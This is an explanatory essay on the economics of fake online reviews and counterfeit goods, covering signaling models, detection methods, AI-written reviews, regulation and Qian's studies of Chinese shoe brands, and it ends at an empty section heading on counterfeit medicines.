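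The seller of a good product also gains more from each new customer, because satisfied customers come back, recommend the product to friends and leave genuine five-star reviews. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that advertising can reveal quality because it pays best for sellers who expect repeat business, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts later developed the idea. Applied to reviews, the argument implies that sellers of good products will buy the most fake ones. Their ratings will be too high, but a shopper who picks the highest-rated product will still get a good one.

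In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, mainly high-quality sellers buy fake reviews, and shoppers end up better informed. The result depends on sales rising faster at higher ratings, so that going from 4.0 to 4.5 stars adds more sales than going from 3.5 to 4.0. He and colleagues thought this was plausible on Amazon, where better-rated products can rank higher in search results.

That condition may not be enough when a site shows a simple average with a maximum of five stars. For example, two chargers might have 20 honest reviews each, with the poor one averaging 3.5 and the good one 4.0. Each seller considers buying enough fake reviews to add half a star for a month. To favour the argument, we can assume that the poor charger is no cheaper to make, and that both sellers pay $20 for a fake review and earn $8 on a sale.

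| | Poor charger, 3.5 to 4.0 | Good charger, 4.0 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews needed | 10 | 20 |
| Cost | $200 | $400 |
| Extra profit if monthly sales at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 stars are 100, 120 and 180 | $160 | $480 |
| Extra profit if they are 100, 130 and 170 | $240 | $320 |

With the first set of sales figures, only the good charger's seller buys reviews. The good charger's rating becomes 4.5 and the poor one's stays at 3.5, which exaggerates the difference but still points shoppers to the right charger. With the second set, sales still rise faster at higher ratings, but only the poor charger's seller finds the reviews worth buying. Both chargers then have 4.0 stars, and shoppers cannot tell them apart. The good charger is at a disadvantage because its average is closer to the maximum, so each fake review raises it by less.

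### What later customers thought

Repeat business was probably not a strong motive for most of the sellers in the Facebook groups. Online workers who classified the products for He and colleagues judged that 63 percent should last at least three years and that people buy only 11 percent several times a year. A satisfied buyer of a cordless vacuum cleaner may recommend it, but will not need another soon.

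The cold-start explanation also fits only a minority of the products, since about 10 percent had been on Amazon for four months or less and had no more than eight reviews. Their sales rose more than other products' sales while sellers were buying fake reviews, but their average ratings fell more afterwards.

Once the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews across the whole sample fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars over eight weeks, according to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short account of the same research. Sales also fell. The share of one-star reviews rose, especially for very new products. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their sellers began buying reviews, more than a fifth of new ratings were one star two months after the buying stopped.

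Some of the change would have happened even if the products were good. Suppose a product gets eight honest reviews a week, one of them with one star, and the seller adds four fake ones. One-star reviews make up 8 percent of the total while the seller is buying reviews and 12.5 percent after the seller stops, although customers are just as satisfied as before. It is fairer to compare the later ratings with those from before the buying began, and He and colleagues found that they were worse than those too. But if earlier fake reviews had already raised the starting ratings, even this comparison exaggerates the decline.

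Customers may also have punished the product for its inflated rating. Someone who expects a 4.5-star charger and gets a 4-star one might leave one star to warn others. Such a review would still suggest that the fake reviews had misled the customer, but it would make the later ratings a poor guide to the product's quality.

He and colleagues therefore examined the words in the one-star reviews. Those written after sellers bought fake reviews more often contained words such as "broke", "stop" and "money", while earlier ones had more words about particular products, such as "duvet". A program that learned these differences could tell whether a review was written before or after the buying 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is fairly weak evidence, partly because a customer cannot complain that a charger broke after three months until it has been on sale for three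 months. But similar words also distinguished these products' reviews from those of competitors, which had generally been on sale for longer.

The abstract of the 2021 paper concluded that sellers used fake reviews mostly for low-quality products and that the practice was "deceiving and harming consumers". The abstract of the journal version, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), keeps the conclusion about low quality but omits the statement about harm. The omission seems right, since ratings do not directly measure what customers lost. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants were more likely to fake reviews after receiving bad ones, which also counts against the advertising argument. Some sellers may have used fake reviews to launch good products, but they do not appear to have been typical in the Facebook sample.

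### What misled buyers lose

A shopping experiment measured buyers' losses more directly. Participants could choose from one superior product, three average ones and one inferior one. Five groups saw positive fake reviews for the inferior product, each on a different version of the site, and a control group saw none. The fake reviews made people more likely to choose a worse product, which cost them an estimated 12 cents for each dollar they spent.

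The experimenters always attached the fake reviews to the worst product, so their estimate applies to shoppers who encounter this kind of deception and does not measure how often shoppers encounter it. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that fake reviews cost consumers more than $770 billion worldwide. At a loss of 12 cents per dollar spent, that would require about $6.4 trillion of spending, roughly the world's total online shopping in a year. The industry figure is hard to believe because every online purchase would have to be as exposed to fake reviews as those in the experiment.

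Fake reviews had less effect on participants who did not already trust customer reviews. Most people seem more trusting. In five experiments between 2018 and 2023, Dezhi Yin and two colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were real or fake. The University of South Florida (2025), where Yin works, attributed the participants' judgments to a "truth bias", a tendency to assume information is true unless there is strong evidence against it.

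### Lost trust and honest sellers

Shoppers who learn to distrust ratings protect themselves, but they may shift the loss onto honest sellers. Suppose 100 sellers have one charger each, of which 40 are good and worth $30 to a shopper, and 60 are poor and worth $12. With honest reviews, only the good chargers would have high ratings, but 20 of the sellers with poor chargers buy high ratings. Each charger sells for what shoppers think a charger with its rating is worth on average.

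| | Shoppers trust every rating | Shoppers know that a third of highly rated chargers are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a highly rated charger | $30 | $24 |
| Total loss to buyers | $360 | $0 |
| Total loss to honest sellers of good chargers | $0 | $240 |
| Total gain to sellers who bought ratings | $360 | $240 |

In the second case, individual buyers can still be unlucky, but those who get a good charger for $24 gain as much in total as the others lose. Honest sellers earn less because of the cheating, even though their chargers and ratings have not changed. If shoppers become too suspicious and think half of the highly rated chargers are poor, the price drops to $21. A good charger that costs $22 to make is then no longer worth selling, and the market begins to lose its best products, as in Akerlof's used-car example.

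The example leaves out another loss. Even if shoppers trust every rating, honest sellers may lose customers to rivals who have bought a better place in the search results.

Well-known brands have less to lose when shoppers stop trusting reviews, because shoppers have other reasons to believe in their products. These brands might even gain if people who distrust ratings choose a familiar name instead. New sellers without a reputation depend more on reviews. He and colleagues suggested that distrust would make it harder for good new sellers to enter the market and would probably reduce innovation, though they did not measure either effect.

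In July 2026, Susan Mudambi and David Schuff published a commentary titled "Online consumer reviews can no longer be trusted". According to Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted* (2026), they think reviews still have some value, but that shoppers and review sites need to get better at judging which ones to believe.

### When a site exposes the seller

Honest businesses suffer less if customers know which rivals cheated. Yelp puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the page of a business that it suspects of manipulating reviews, usually for about 90 days. Research by Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, suggests that these businesses can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026).

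Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, also found that consumers penalized businesses with alerts, while the review site's reputation improved. In both studies, the site exposed the businesses, so the results do not show that shoppers can spot fake reviews themselves. A business that escapes an alert can keep the extra sales. The penalty is probably heavier for a restaurant, which cannot easily move or change its name, than for an online seller who can open a new account.

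## How fake reviews are detected and punished

Sellers rarely admit to buying reviews, and a well-made fake reads like an honest review. Researchers can catch some by watching the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, but this misses sellers who recruit privately. To find them, researchers and review sites look for indirect evidence in where people post, which reviews a site's software rejects, who reviewed which products, and how the reviews are written.

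### The same hotel on two websites

In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia, a booking site, accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia was therefore expensive, and the site could trace the reviewer through the card payment. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on the two sites.

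The average hotel had 3.5 stars on TripAdvisor and nearly 4 on Expedia, but the two sites may simply attract different people. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap was wider where somebody had more reason to cheat. If T is the share of a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews with one or two stars, and E is the same share on Expedia, their comparison amounts to

(T − E for hotels with a close rival) − (T − E for hotels without one).

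If TripAdvisor's users are just harsher, T − E is larger for both groups of hotels and the difference cancels out.

One would expect the most faking from independent hotels with small owners, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel the owner has. For example, after an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

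The results matched this prediction. Hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to their Expedia reviews, than isolated hotels did. The average hotel had 30 bad reviews. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners, against an average of 37.

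The evidence from bad reviews is more convincing than the evidence from good ones. TripAdvisor's users might like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra praise without any cheating. It is harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

This method measures only differences between kinds of hotel and cannot identify individual fake reviews. If every hotel posted ten fake reviews of itself, the comparison would not detect them. A hotel could also evade it by paying for bookings on Expedia and posting fake reviews there, although few would find that worth the money.

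### What Yelp's filter rejects

Yelp uses software to filter out suspicious reviews. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas treated the rejected reviews as a stand-in for fake ones. The filter had rejected about 16 percent of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants with few reviews were more likely to have suspicious ones, and chains were less likely.

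A rejected review is not necessarily fake. As in the Chicago example, let b be the share of reviews that are fake, d the share of fakes that the filter catches, and f the share of honest reviews that it rejects by mistake. The share it rejects is then

r = db + f(1 − b), which gives b = (r − f) / (d − f).

If a filter catches 60 percent of fake reviews and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest ones, a rejection rate of 16 percent means that 20 percent of reviews are fake. If it catches 90 percent and wrongly rejects 10 percent, the same rejection rate means that only 7.5 percent are fake.

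The filter can also distort the pattern if it tends to reject extreme reviews whether or not they are fake. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings. This sample has its own bias, since a sting catches only businesses willing to deal with a stranger.

Sellers can learn what a review site's filter rejects and avoid it. Clumsy fakes will then be overrepresented among the rejected reviews, and a researcher who studies only rejected reviews will learn little about the fakes that get through.

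### Products that share reviewers

Sellers who buy Amazon reviews have to get them from people willing to write them, a much smaller group than the millions of customers who might review an honest product. Those people also work for other sellers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses this overlap in reviewers to look for products with bought reviews rather than for individual fakes. It starts with the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products.

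Researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. The most useful measure was the *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs among a product's linked products that are also linked to each other. Suppose a charger shares reviewers with four other products, which make six possible pairs. If its reviewers all work for the same few sellers, five of the six pairs might be linked, for a coefficient of 0.83. If the four products are a kettle, a novel, a tent and a lamp bought by ordinary customers, perhaps one pair is linked, for a coefficient of 0.17.

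The researchers trained a program on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Buyers of fake reviews caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

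Checking for shared reviewers caught far more cheats than analyzing the words in reviews, but it also led to more than twice as many false accusations. Given these figures, it is odd that He and colleagues mentioned the need to avoid false positives as a reason to prefer the network of shared reviewers. A site could reduce false accusations by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a product, and the network was slightly better at ranking products by suspicion. It ranked a random product with bought reviews as more suspicious than a random product without them 89 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the word analysis.

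More than a third of the products in this study had bought reviews. As with the Chicago teachers, a larger share of those flagged would be wrongly flagged where cheating is rarer. If only 5 percent of products had bought reviews, the same error rates would mean that nearly four in five flagged products were wrongly flagged. The true share may be lower, because some of the competing products may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

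A site can use this method without a list of known cheats. He et al. used a program to sort about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their links and other data. Two groups, with only 3.4 percent of the products, contained about 70 percent of those that a separate program, trained on known cheats, flagged as likely buyers of fake reviews. The trained program also relied heavily on shared reviewers, so the results were bound to overlap to some extent.

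Outsiders can run such checks too. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) used only public data to identify 92 percent of a set of reviewers already known from recruitment campaigns. It estimated that about one in eight of Amazon's five-star reviews from verified purchases in 2023 belonged to a pattern of coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be genuine, since people who sell reviews also buy things for themselves. But the estimate suggests that requiring a purchase does not stop sellers who are willing to refund it.

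Network analysis does not catch a seller whose relatives each write only one review. Larger sellers could spread their requests over more people, but they would have to keep finding new reviewers. This makes network evidence harder to hide than suspicious wording.

### What the words give away

Programs that classify text use differences in language to tell fake reviews from real ones. In one early study, which Mayzlin and colleagues discuss, researchers hired people online to write fake hotel reviews and compared these reviews with genuine ones. The genuine reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. But the hired writers had never visited the hotels, and a hotel employee writing a fake review would know the layout.

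Brett Hollenbeck, an economist who worked on the network study, explained in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that paid reviewers also have a strong reason to sound authentic. If a site starts rejecting a certain phrase, they can easily stop using it.

Language models have made it easier to fake reviews. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 300 British adults 50 reviews. Half were real Amazon reviews and half came from OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers had told to vary its style and include about as many mistakes as real customers make. Participants classified 50.8 percent correctly, about the same as chance. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones.

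Language models were no better at judging reviews, and tended to classify most of them as real. Purpose-built detectors may do better. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) tested one on reviews from a Google model whose output was not in the detector's training data, and recommended the detector for shopping sites. Other researchers have found that detectors fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) reviewed this research in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* and judged the evidence mixed.

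Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not reliably tell fake reviews from honest ones. A customer with poor English may use a language model to tidy up an honest complaint, and many of the reviewers in the Facebook groups presumably wrote their false praise themselves.

### Signs of machine-written reviews on Trustpilot

Lerman and colleagues looked for the effects of language models on reviews without classifying any text. Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, marks reviews as verified if it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers reasoned that if language models help people write fakes, unverified reviews should change when better or cheaper models appear, but verified ones should not. They examined 2.8 million reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut its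 prices.

After these dates, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, which barely changed, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect came from new models rather than lower prices. Lerman and colleagues suggested that businesses were using the models mainly to attack rivals.

The increase, about one review in 300, is small and has other possible explanations. The data exclude reviews that Trustpilot had already removed, so businesses may have posted just as much fake praise as before but got less of it past the filter. The researchers also expected machine-written reviews to resemble each other, but found no significant change in how similar the reviews were. The timing of the increase is suggestive but doesn't show who wrote the extra bad reviews.

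### A hundred businesses in Singapore

Posting a fake review requires an account and, on some sites, proof of purchase. On September 30, 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator described an operation that had automated the writing of reviews but still needed people to post them. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the director of a company called Reputifly had allegedly supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral services, hair studios and restaurants.

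The operation used AI to write reviews with local details and small imperfections, partly by drawing on a business's genuine four- and five-star reviews. It then paid people recruited through Telegram, a messaging app, to post them. Packages cost $139 to $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. The operation offered to replace any reviews that a site removed, up to 30 percent of the number purchased.

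This guarantee protected customers from the most common penalty, which was having their reviews deleted. A restaurant that bought ten reviews and lost three could get three more at the supplier's expense. To deter the restaurant, a site would have to do more than delete the reviews.

Accounts and payments are more likely than the text of the reviews to expose such an operation. An earlier Singapore investigation into a car-detailing business began when a customer found a review under her own name that she had not written. Seven other customers confirmed that the same had happened to them, according to CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025). The reviews were AI-generated, but the regulator did not need to analyse the text to prove they were fake.

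Meng and colleagues concluded that review sites need reliable ways to verify purchases. Verification would make fake reviews more expensive to post, as it did on Expedia, but not impossible.

### Why removals are not a count of fakes

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The 2025 figure was 11 percent of the 70 million reviews submitted, and automated systems caught more than 90 percent of those removed.

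The increase could mean that faking is getting worse or that detection is getting better. The table shows two invented histories that both fit the removal counts, assuming Trustpilot removed no honest reviews.

| | Fakes submitted, 2024 | Share caught, 2024 | Fakes submitted, 2025 | Share caught, 2025 | Fakes left on the site, 2024 | Fakes left on the site, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 10 million | 45% | 10 million | 78% | 5.5 million | 2.2 million |
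| More faking | 10 million | 45% | 17.3 million | 45% | 5.5 million | 9.5 million |

Readers are much better off than the year before in the first case and much worse off in the second. Both explanations may be partly true, since Trustpilot has said that people are using AI to deceive on a larger scale, but it has also invested in detection.

Some fake reviews get through. The British consumer group Which? signed up with review brokers, and its fake reviews appeared on Google, according to its report *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. A count of removals can include the same fake more than once if a supplier keeps replacing it.

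Sites also differ in what they count. Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025 and published more than a billion, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). The 292 million include reviews that broke any of Google's policies, not only fake ones.

### Laws in the United States and Britain

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by company insiders or their relatives who do not disclose the connection, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation at the end of 2025.

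That is far more than a fake review earns. The charger seller in the earlier example stood to gain $10,000 from fake reviews that cost $5,000. If the seller bought 20 reviews and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.06 million, so a one in 200 chance of paying it would be enough to make the purchase unprofitable. But, as in the earlier example, the penalty does not deter a seller if nobody can collect it.

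On December 22, 2025, 14 months after its Consumer Review Rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. The law firm Arnold & Porter called the letters one of the first major steps in enforcing the rule, in *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). The letters were not findings of liability, as the law firm Venable noted in *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025).

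In 2024 the agency took action against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant included a feature for generating customer reviews. It later reopened the settled case and cancelled its order, a step that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described as exceptionally rare.

In April 2025, Britain banned fake reviews and paid reviews that do not disclose the payment. The law also bars businesses from hiding bad reviews or displaying misleading star ratings, and it requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove banned reviews, according to Bristows' *The CMA's crackdown on fake reviews continues*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, can decide without going to court whether a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

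In March 2026, the regulator announced investigations into five companies, which the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* describes:

- Autotrader, a car sales site, and Feefo, which handles its reviews, may have left out some one-star reviews.
- Dignity, a funeral company, may have asked its staff to write positive reviews.
- Just Eat, a food delivery company, may have inflated the star ratings of some restaurants and grocers.
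- Pasta Evangelists, a food company, may have offered discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing it.

The CMA had not reached any conclusions when it announced the investigations. All five businesses are established and easy for a regulator to find and fine, unlike the little-known sellers in the Facebook groups, whom only Amazon may be able to punish.

The CMA has therefore also put pressure on the sites. Google has formally agreed to penalize people who write fake reviews and British businesses that use them to boost their ratings, and to put warnings on those businesses' profiles. Amazon has agreed to improve its systems.

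In Singapore, 45 of the first 47 businesses investigated admitted to buying reviews from Reputifly's director. They promised to stop, remove the fakes and publish an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The director also admitted his part and agreed to stop. AsiaOne listed no fines among the measures, but displaying an apology to customers may be a considerable punishment for a business such as a hair studio.

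### Do penalties deter?

The hotel study provides some indirect evidence that the risk of exposure deters fake reviews. Owners with many hotels have more to lose from exposure, and they appear to fake fewer reviews. However, someone who owns and runs a single hotel also keeps all the extra profit, unlike an employee of a large company, so small owners may fake more because they gain more. The finding that chain restaurants cheat less on Yelp has a similar problem, because chains also benefit less from their ratings.

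British businesses respond to regulators. After checking more than 100 businesses that publish reviews, the CMA sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and 90 percent made changes. But these changes to publishers' procedures do not show that the number of fake reviews fell. Trustpilot's removals rose in 2025, the year the British ban took effect, but that could mean either that the ban failed or that detection improved. Neither figure tracks fakes before and after a penalty, which the New York researchers did for inflated exam scores.

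Sites can also deter sellers by removing the gain from fake reviews. Sherry He and colleagues argued that Amazon should target the sellers rather than the reviewers, but they were wary of bans. A ban would do serious harm to an honest seller flagged by mistake, and it would give unscrupulous sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals. They suggested moving suspected products down the search results far enough to cancel the extra sales. This would work even on a seller in another country that no regulator could fine. The seller could start again with a new account, but it would lose the reviews it had paid for.

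## Counterfeit goods and their effect on buyers and genuine makers

Counterfeiters fake a trademark, the legally protected name or logo on a product. Buyers have reason to trust a trademark because its owner would lose future sales by putting it on poor goods, but a counterfeiter does not share that risk.

### What a trademark puts at risk

A hypothetical shoemaker can make good shoes for $35 a pair or bad ones for $20, and buyers can't tell the difference until they have worn them for a few months. She sells good shoes for $40, making a profit of $5 a pair every year. If she secretly switched to bad ones, she would save $15 a pair for a year, but then nobody would buy from her again. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the lost profit of $5 a year forever is worth $50 today, more than three times what she would gain by switching.

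In general, let p be the price, c the cost of a good pair, b the cost of a bad pair and r the interest rate. Staying honest pays when

(p − c) / r ≥ c − b, or p ≥ c + r(c − b).

With these figures, the price has to be at least $36.50. If competition drove it down to $35, the cost of making good shoes, the maker would have no future profit to protect and would gain by cutting corners. The premium that buyers pay for a trusted name is therefore part of the maker's reason to keep making good shoes.

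A counterfeiter can sell $20 shoes for $40 by copying a brand, then copy a different one once buyers grow wary of the first. Counterfeiters copy someone else's brand, whereas the teachers in Chicago and Atlanta falsified their own pupils' scores and the sellers on Amazon bought ratings for their own products. The brand's owner loses from the cheating and so has a strong reason to fight it. Atlanta's school district had no such reason while false scores made it look successful.

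### Who is deceived

A *deceptive counterfeit* is a copy that its buyer believes is genuine. The buyer of a *non-deceptive counterfeit* knows it is a copy, perhaps because a market stall is selling a $2,000 handbag for $60. *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1986) separates markets by this distinction and counts buyers who strongly suspect a copy as not deceived.

A buyer who carries the $60 handbag to a dinner may well deceive the other guests, but the bag is still a non-deceptive counterfeit because the definition depends only on what the buyer believes. If the owner later sells it online as genuine for $900, it becomes a deceptive one. The terms therefore describe a sale more than an object, and a crate of copied handbags at a port could be sold as either. Grossman and Shapiro similarly noted that some buyers may knowingly choose a copy that fools others.

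Whether a buyer loses anything from unauthorised extra production depends on what she took the brand's mark to promise. Suppose a brand's owner orders 10,000 pairs of shoes from a factory, which makes another 2,000 at night and sells them privately. The extra pairs are counterfeits because the owner has not allowed the factory to put the mark on them. A customer who pays full price for a pair is deceived about who authorised it, but the shoes may be just as good. She may get the sturdy shoes she expected, but she loses something if she also took the mark to mean that the owner had inspected them and would replace a faulty pair.

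### When buyers are deceived

Grossman and Shapiro (1988), in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, analysed deceptive counterfeits. Their argument starts from these premises:

- Owners of trademarks have built reputations for good quality.
- Foreign suppliers can sell low-quality goods honestly, or put a trusted brand's mark on them.
- Buyers who choose the brand cannot tell originals from copies, but they know that some copies are about and allow for them.

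It follows that buyers will pay less for the brand as copies become more common, even though the originals are as good as ever. To continue the example, suppose a good pair of shoes is worth $40 to a buyer and a copy is worth $15. If s is the share of pairs that are copies, buyers will pay

40(1 − s) + 15s = 40 − 25s.

| Share of copies | Price of any pair | Maker's yearly profit on a pair | Value today of that profit for ever | One-off gain from switching to bad shoes |
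|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40.00 | $5.00 | $50.00 | $15.00 |
| 10% | $37.50 | $2.50 | $25.00 | $15.00 |
| 15% | $36.25 | $1.25 | $12.50 | $15.00 |

As with bought ratings, buyers who allow for the fakes break even on average, and the loss falls on the honest maker.

Once copies pass 14 percent in this example, the genuine maker also does better by switching to bad shoes. So a fairly small amount of counterfeiting can lower the quality of the originals. The real threshold could be lower, because a customer with a bad pair may assume it was a copy and forgive the brand. But the example ignores that buyers can protect themselves by going to a shop they trust.

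### When only onlookers are deceived

A different puzzle is why anyone makes non-deceptive counterfeits. A factory that produces cheap watches could sell them legally under its own name, without paying to copy a design or risking that the authorities seize the goods. Grossman and Shapiro reasoned that buyers who knowingly pay more for a copy than for a plain watch that works equally well must want the name itself. The watch is a *status good*, one that brings its owner prestige apart from any practical use.

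The rest of their argument also assumes that a brand's prestige falls as more people wear it, and that onlookers count copies as originals because they cannot tell them apart. It assumes that people who care most about a watch's quality also care most about its prestige, and that counterfeiters compete with each other until the price of a copy only just covers its cost.

Buyers who value the brand's prestige most then buy originals, those who value it least buy plain watches, and those in between buy copies. If a copy costs $50 and a plain watch costs $20, the last person willing to buy a copy must value the prestige at $30, the difference in price. The brand's owner therefore can no longer make the brand more exclusive by selling fewer originals, because the extra prestige would attract new buyers of copies until it disappeared.

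The invented figures below show who gains and who loses. At first, 100 people own original watches, and each values the prestige at $150. Then 200 people who used to wear plain watches buy copies.

| | Owners of originals | Buyers of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 200 |
| Change in prestige for each, on average | −$50 | +$60 |
| Extra spending by each | $0 | $30 |
| Total gain or loss | −$5,000 | +$6,000 |

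Buyers of copies gain because they get the prestige without paying for a fine watch they don't particularly want. Owners of originals lose even though their watches have not changed. On these figures the gains are larger than the losses, but if each owner had lost $70 of prestige, the losses would have exceeded the gains. The table also assumes that the price of an original stays the same. In the model, competition from copies limits what makers can charge, so owners may recover part of their loss at the makers' expense.

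Seizing copies does not necessarily help either. If a copy costs b to make and the authorities seize and destroy a share φ of them, counterfeiters have to charge

q = b / (1 − φ)

to break even. A copy that costs $40 to make will sell for $50 if the authorities destroy one in five. Stricter enforcement restores some of the brand's prestige, but the remaining buyers of copies pay for the watches destroyed. Grossman and Shapiro could not show that enforcement is worthwhile in general, even before counting the cost of inspectors. They did show that it is if everyone values prestige equally.

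Their calculation leaves out any harm to the onlookers, who are the only people deceived. That is reasonable if a dinner guest is merely impressed, but less so if someone lends money to a stranger partly because of an expensive-looking watch.

### Shoe brands in China

Genuine makers' losses are hard to measure because counterfeiters prefer to copy popular brands. In a simple comparison, copied brands might outsell others because their high sales attracted the copies. Qian (2011), in *Counterfeiters*, avoided this problem in a study of 31 brands that sold shoes in China between 1993 and 2004.

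In the mid-1990s, a series of accidents involving food, gas and other hazardous products led China's quality inspectors to move staff and money to those industries. The share of their resources that went to footwear fell from about 11 percent to 2 percent, which gave counterfeiters an opportunity for reasons unrelated to shoe sales. The typical brand in the sample had no recorded counterfeits before 1995, but the average afterwards was 857,100 pairs a year.

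Some brands suffered more than others. After the change they had to find counterfeits themselves, but only the authorities could shut down a counterfeiter, so a brand on good terms with the inspectors got more help. Qian measured these relationships by the number of working days the agency took to approve each brand's quality certificate. The waiting time was closely related to whether the brand's managers and the officials had studied or worked in the same places, and hardly related to the brand's size, sales or quality.

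At its simplest, the study compares changes in sales at poorly connected and well-connected brands. China's rapid growth should affect both groups and so cancel out. Qian's full method used the cut in enforcement and the waiting times to predict when each brand would face counterfeits, then estimated how sales changed with the predicted counterfeiting. Qian tracked existing lines of shoes separately from new ones so that an improved range would not distort the results.

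| Quality of the original shoes | Average price | Estimated effect of counterfeits on pairs sold |
|---|---|---|
| High | $43 | 63% more |
| Medium | $27 | No significant change |
| Low | $17 | 53% fewer |

Counterfeiters copied the look of shoes across a brand's range, but they made all the copies from similarly poor materials and charged as little as a quarter of the original's price. A copy was therefore a fairly close substitute for the brand's cheapest shoes but a poor one for its best.

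Lost sales of cheap shoes are easy to explain, but the increase at the top surprised even the brands' managers. Qian's explanation is that copies also advertise a brand. People who see the name on many feet may conclude that it is fashionable, and some of those who can afford good shoes buy the original. The increase was larger where advertising should matter more:

- Sales of high-end shoes nearly doubled at brands without official "renowned" status, but rose by only about a quarter at renowned ones.
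- Dress shoes and women's high boots gained more than less fashionable styles.
- Shoes designed for young people gained more than those for older customers.

Newer brands gained more than older ones from the advertising effect of counterfeits on their best shoes, but sales of their cheap shoes also fell sharply, since few customers were loyal enough to insist on the original. The gain in high-end sales was largest soon after counterfeits appeared and then shrank, possibly because some people blamed the brand for poorly made copies. Qian estimated that counterfeits accounted for 29 percent of the growth in the value of high-end sales.

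Good connections might have helped a brand in other ways after 1995, for example by making it easier to open shops. Poorly connected brands would then have sold fewer shoes even without counterfeits, which could help explain their lost sales of cheap shoes but not their increased sales of expensive ones. If connections did bring other favours, the true gain in sales of expensive shoes is probably larger than Qian's estimate, and the true loss in sales of cheap shoes smaller. A more basic weakness is that the records cover only counterfeits that the brands or inspectors found, in a sample of 31 companies.

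### Better-looking shoes

*Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2008) reports that brands with less government protection responded to counterfeits by improving their products, doing more of their own policing and opening more of their own shops. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Qian, 2025) recounts that genuine makers' prices dipped when counterfeits arrived, but within two years their prices were about 35 percent higher and their production costs about 25 percent higher.

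An early draft, Qian's *Pricing and Marketing Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters and Imitators* (2006), reports that companies improved their products by replacing ordinary leather with snake, crocodile and kangaroo skin, and by importing Italian machines to press patterns into it. Counterfeiters would have struggled to match those patterns, because China granted import licences only to registered companies. The patterns were therefore a signal that was hard to fake, like the course in Spence's example.

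But the draft found no matching improvement in comfort, sturdiness or grip. Its evidence here is weak because it came from the companies' own catalogues, which had advertised these qualities all along. Qian reported the same pattern from later research with two colleagues, in which brands improved the qualities customers can see in a shop but not those that only show with wear. Buyers of originals seem to have paid more for shoes that were easier to recognize as genuine but no more durable, which mainly helped those who would otherwise have bought a copy by mistake.

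Company-owned shops gave buyers another way to avoid copies. Each shop needed official approval and had to display the certificate, so opening a fake one would mainly have helped the authorities find the counterfeits. In the draft, each additional shop was associated with an average fall of about 2 percent in the following year's counterfeit sales relative to the brand's own sales.

### Medicines that do not work

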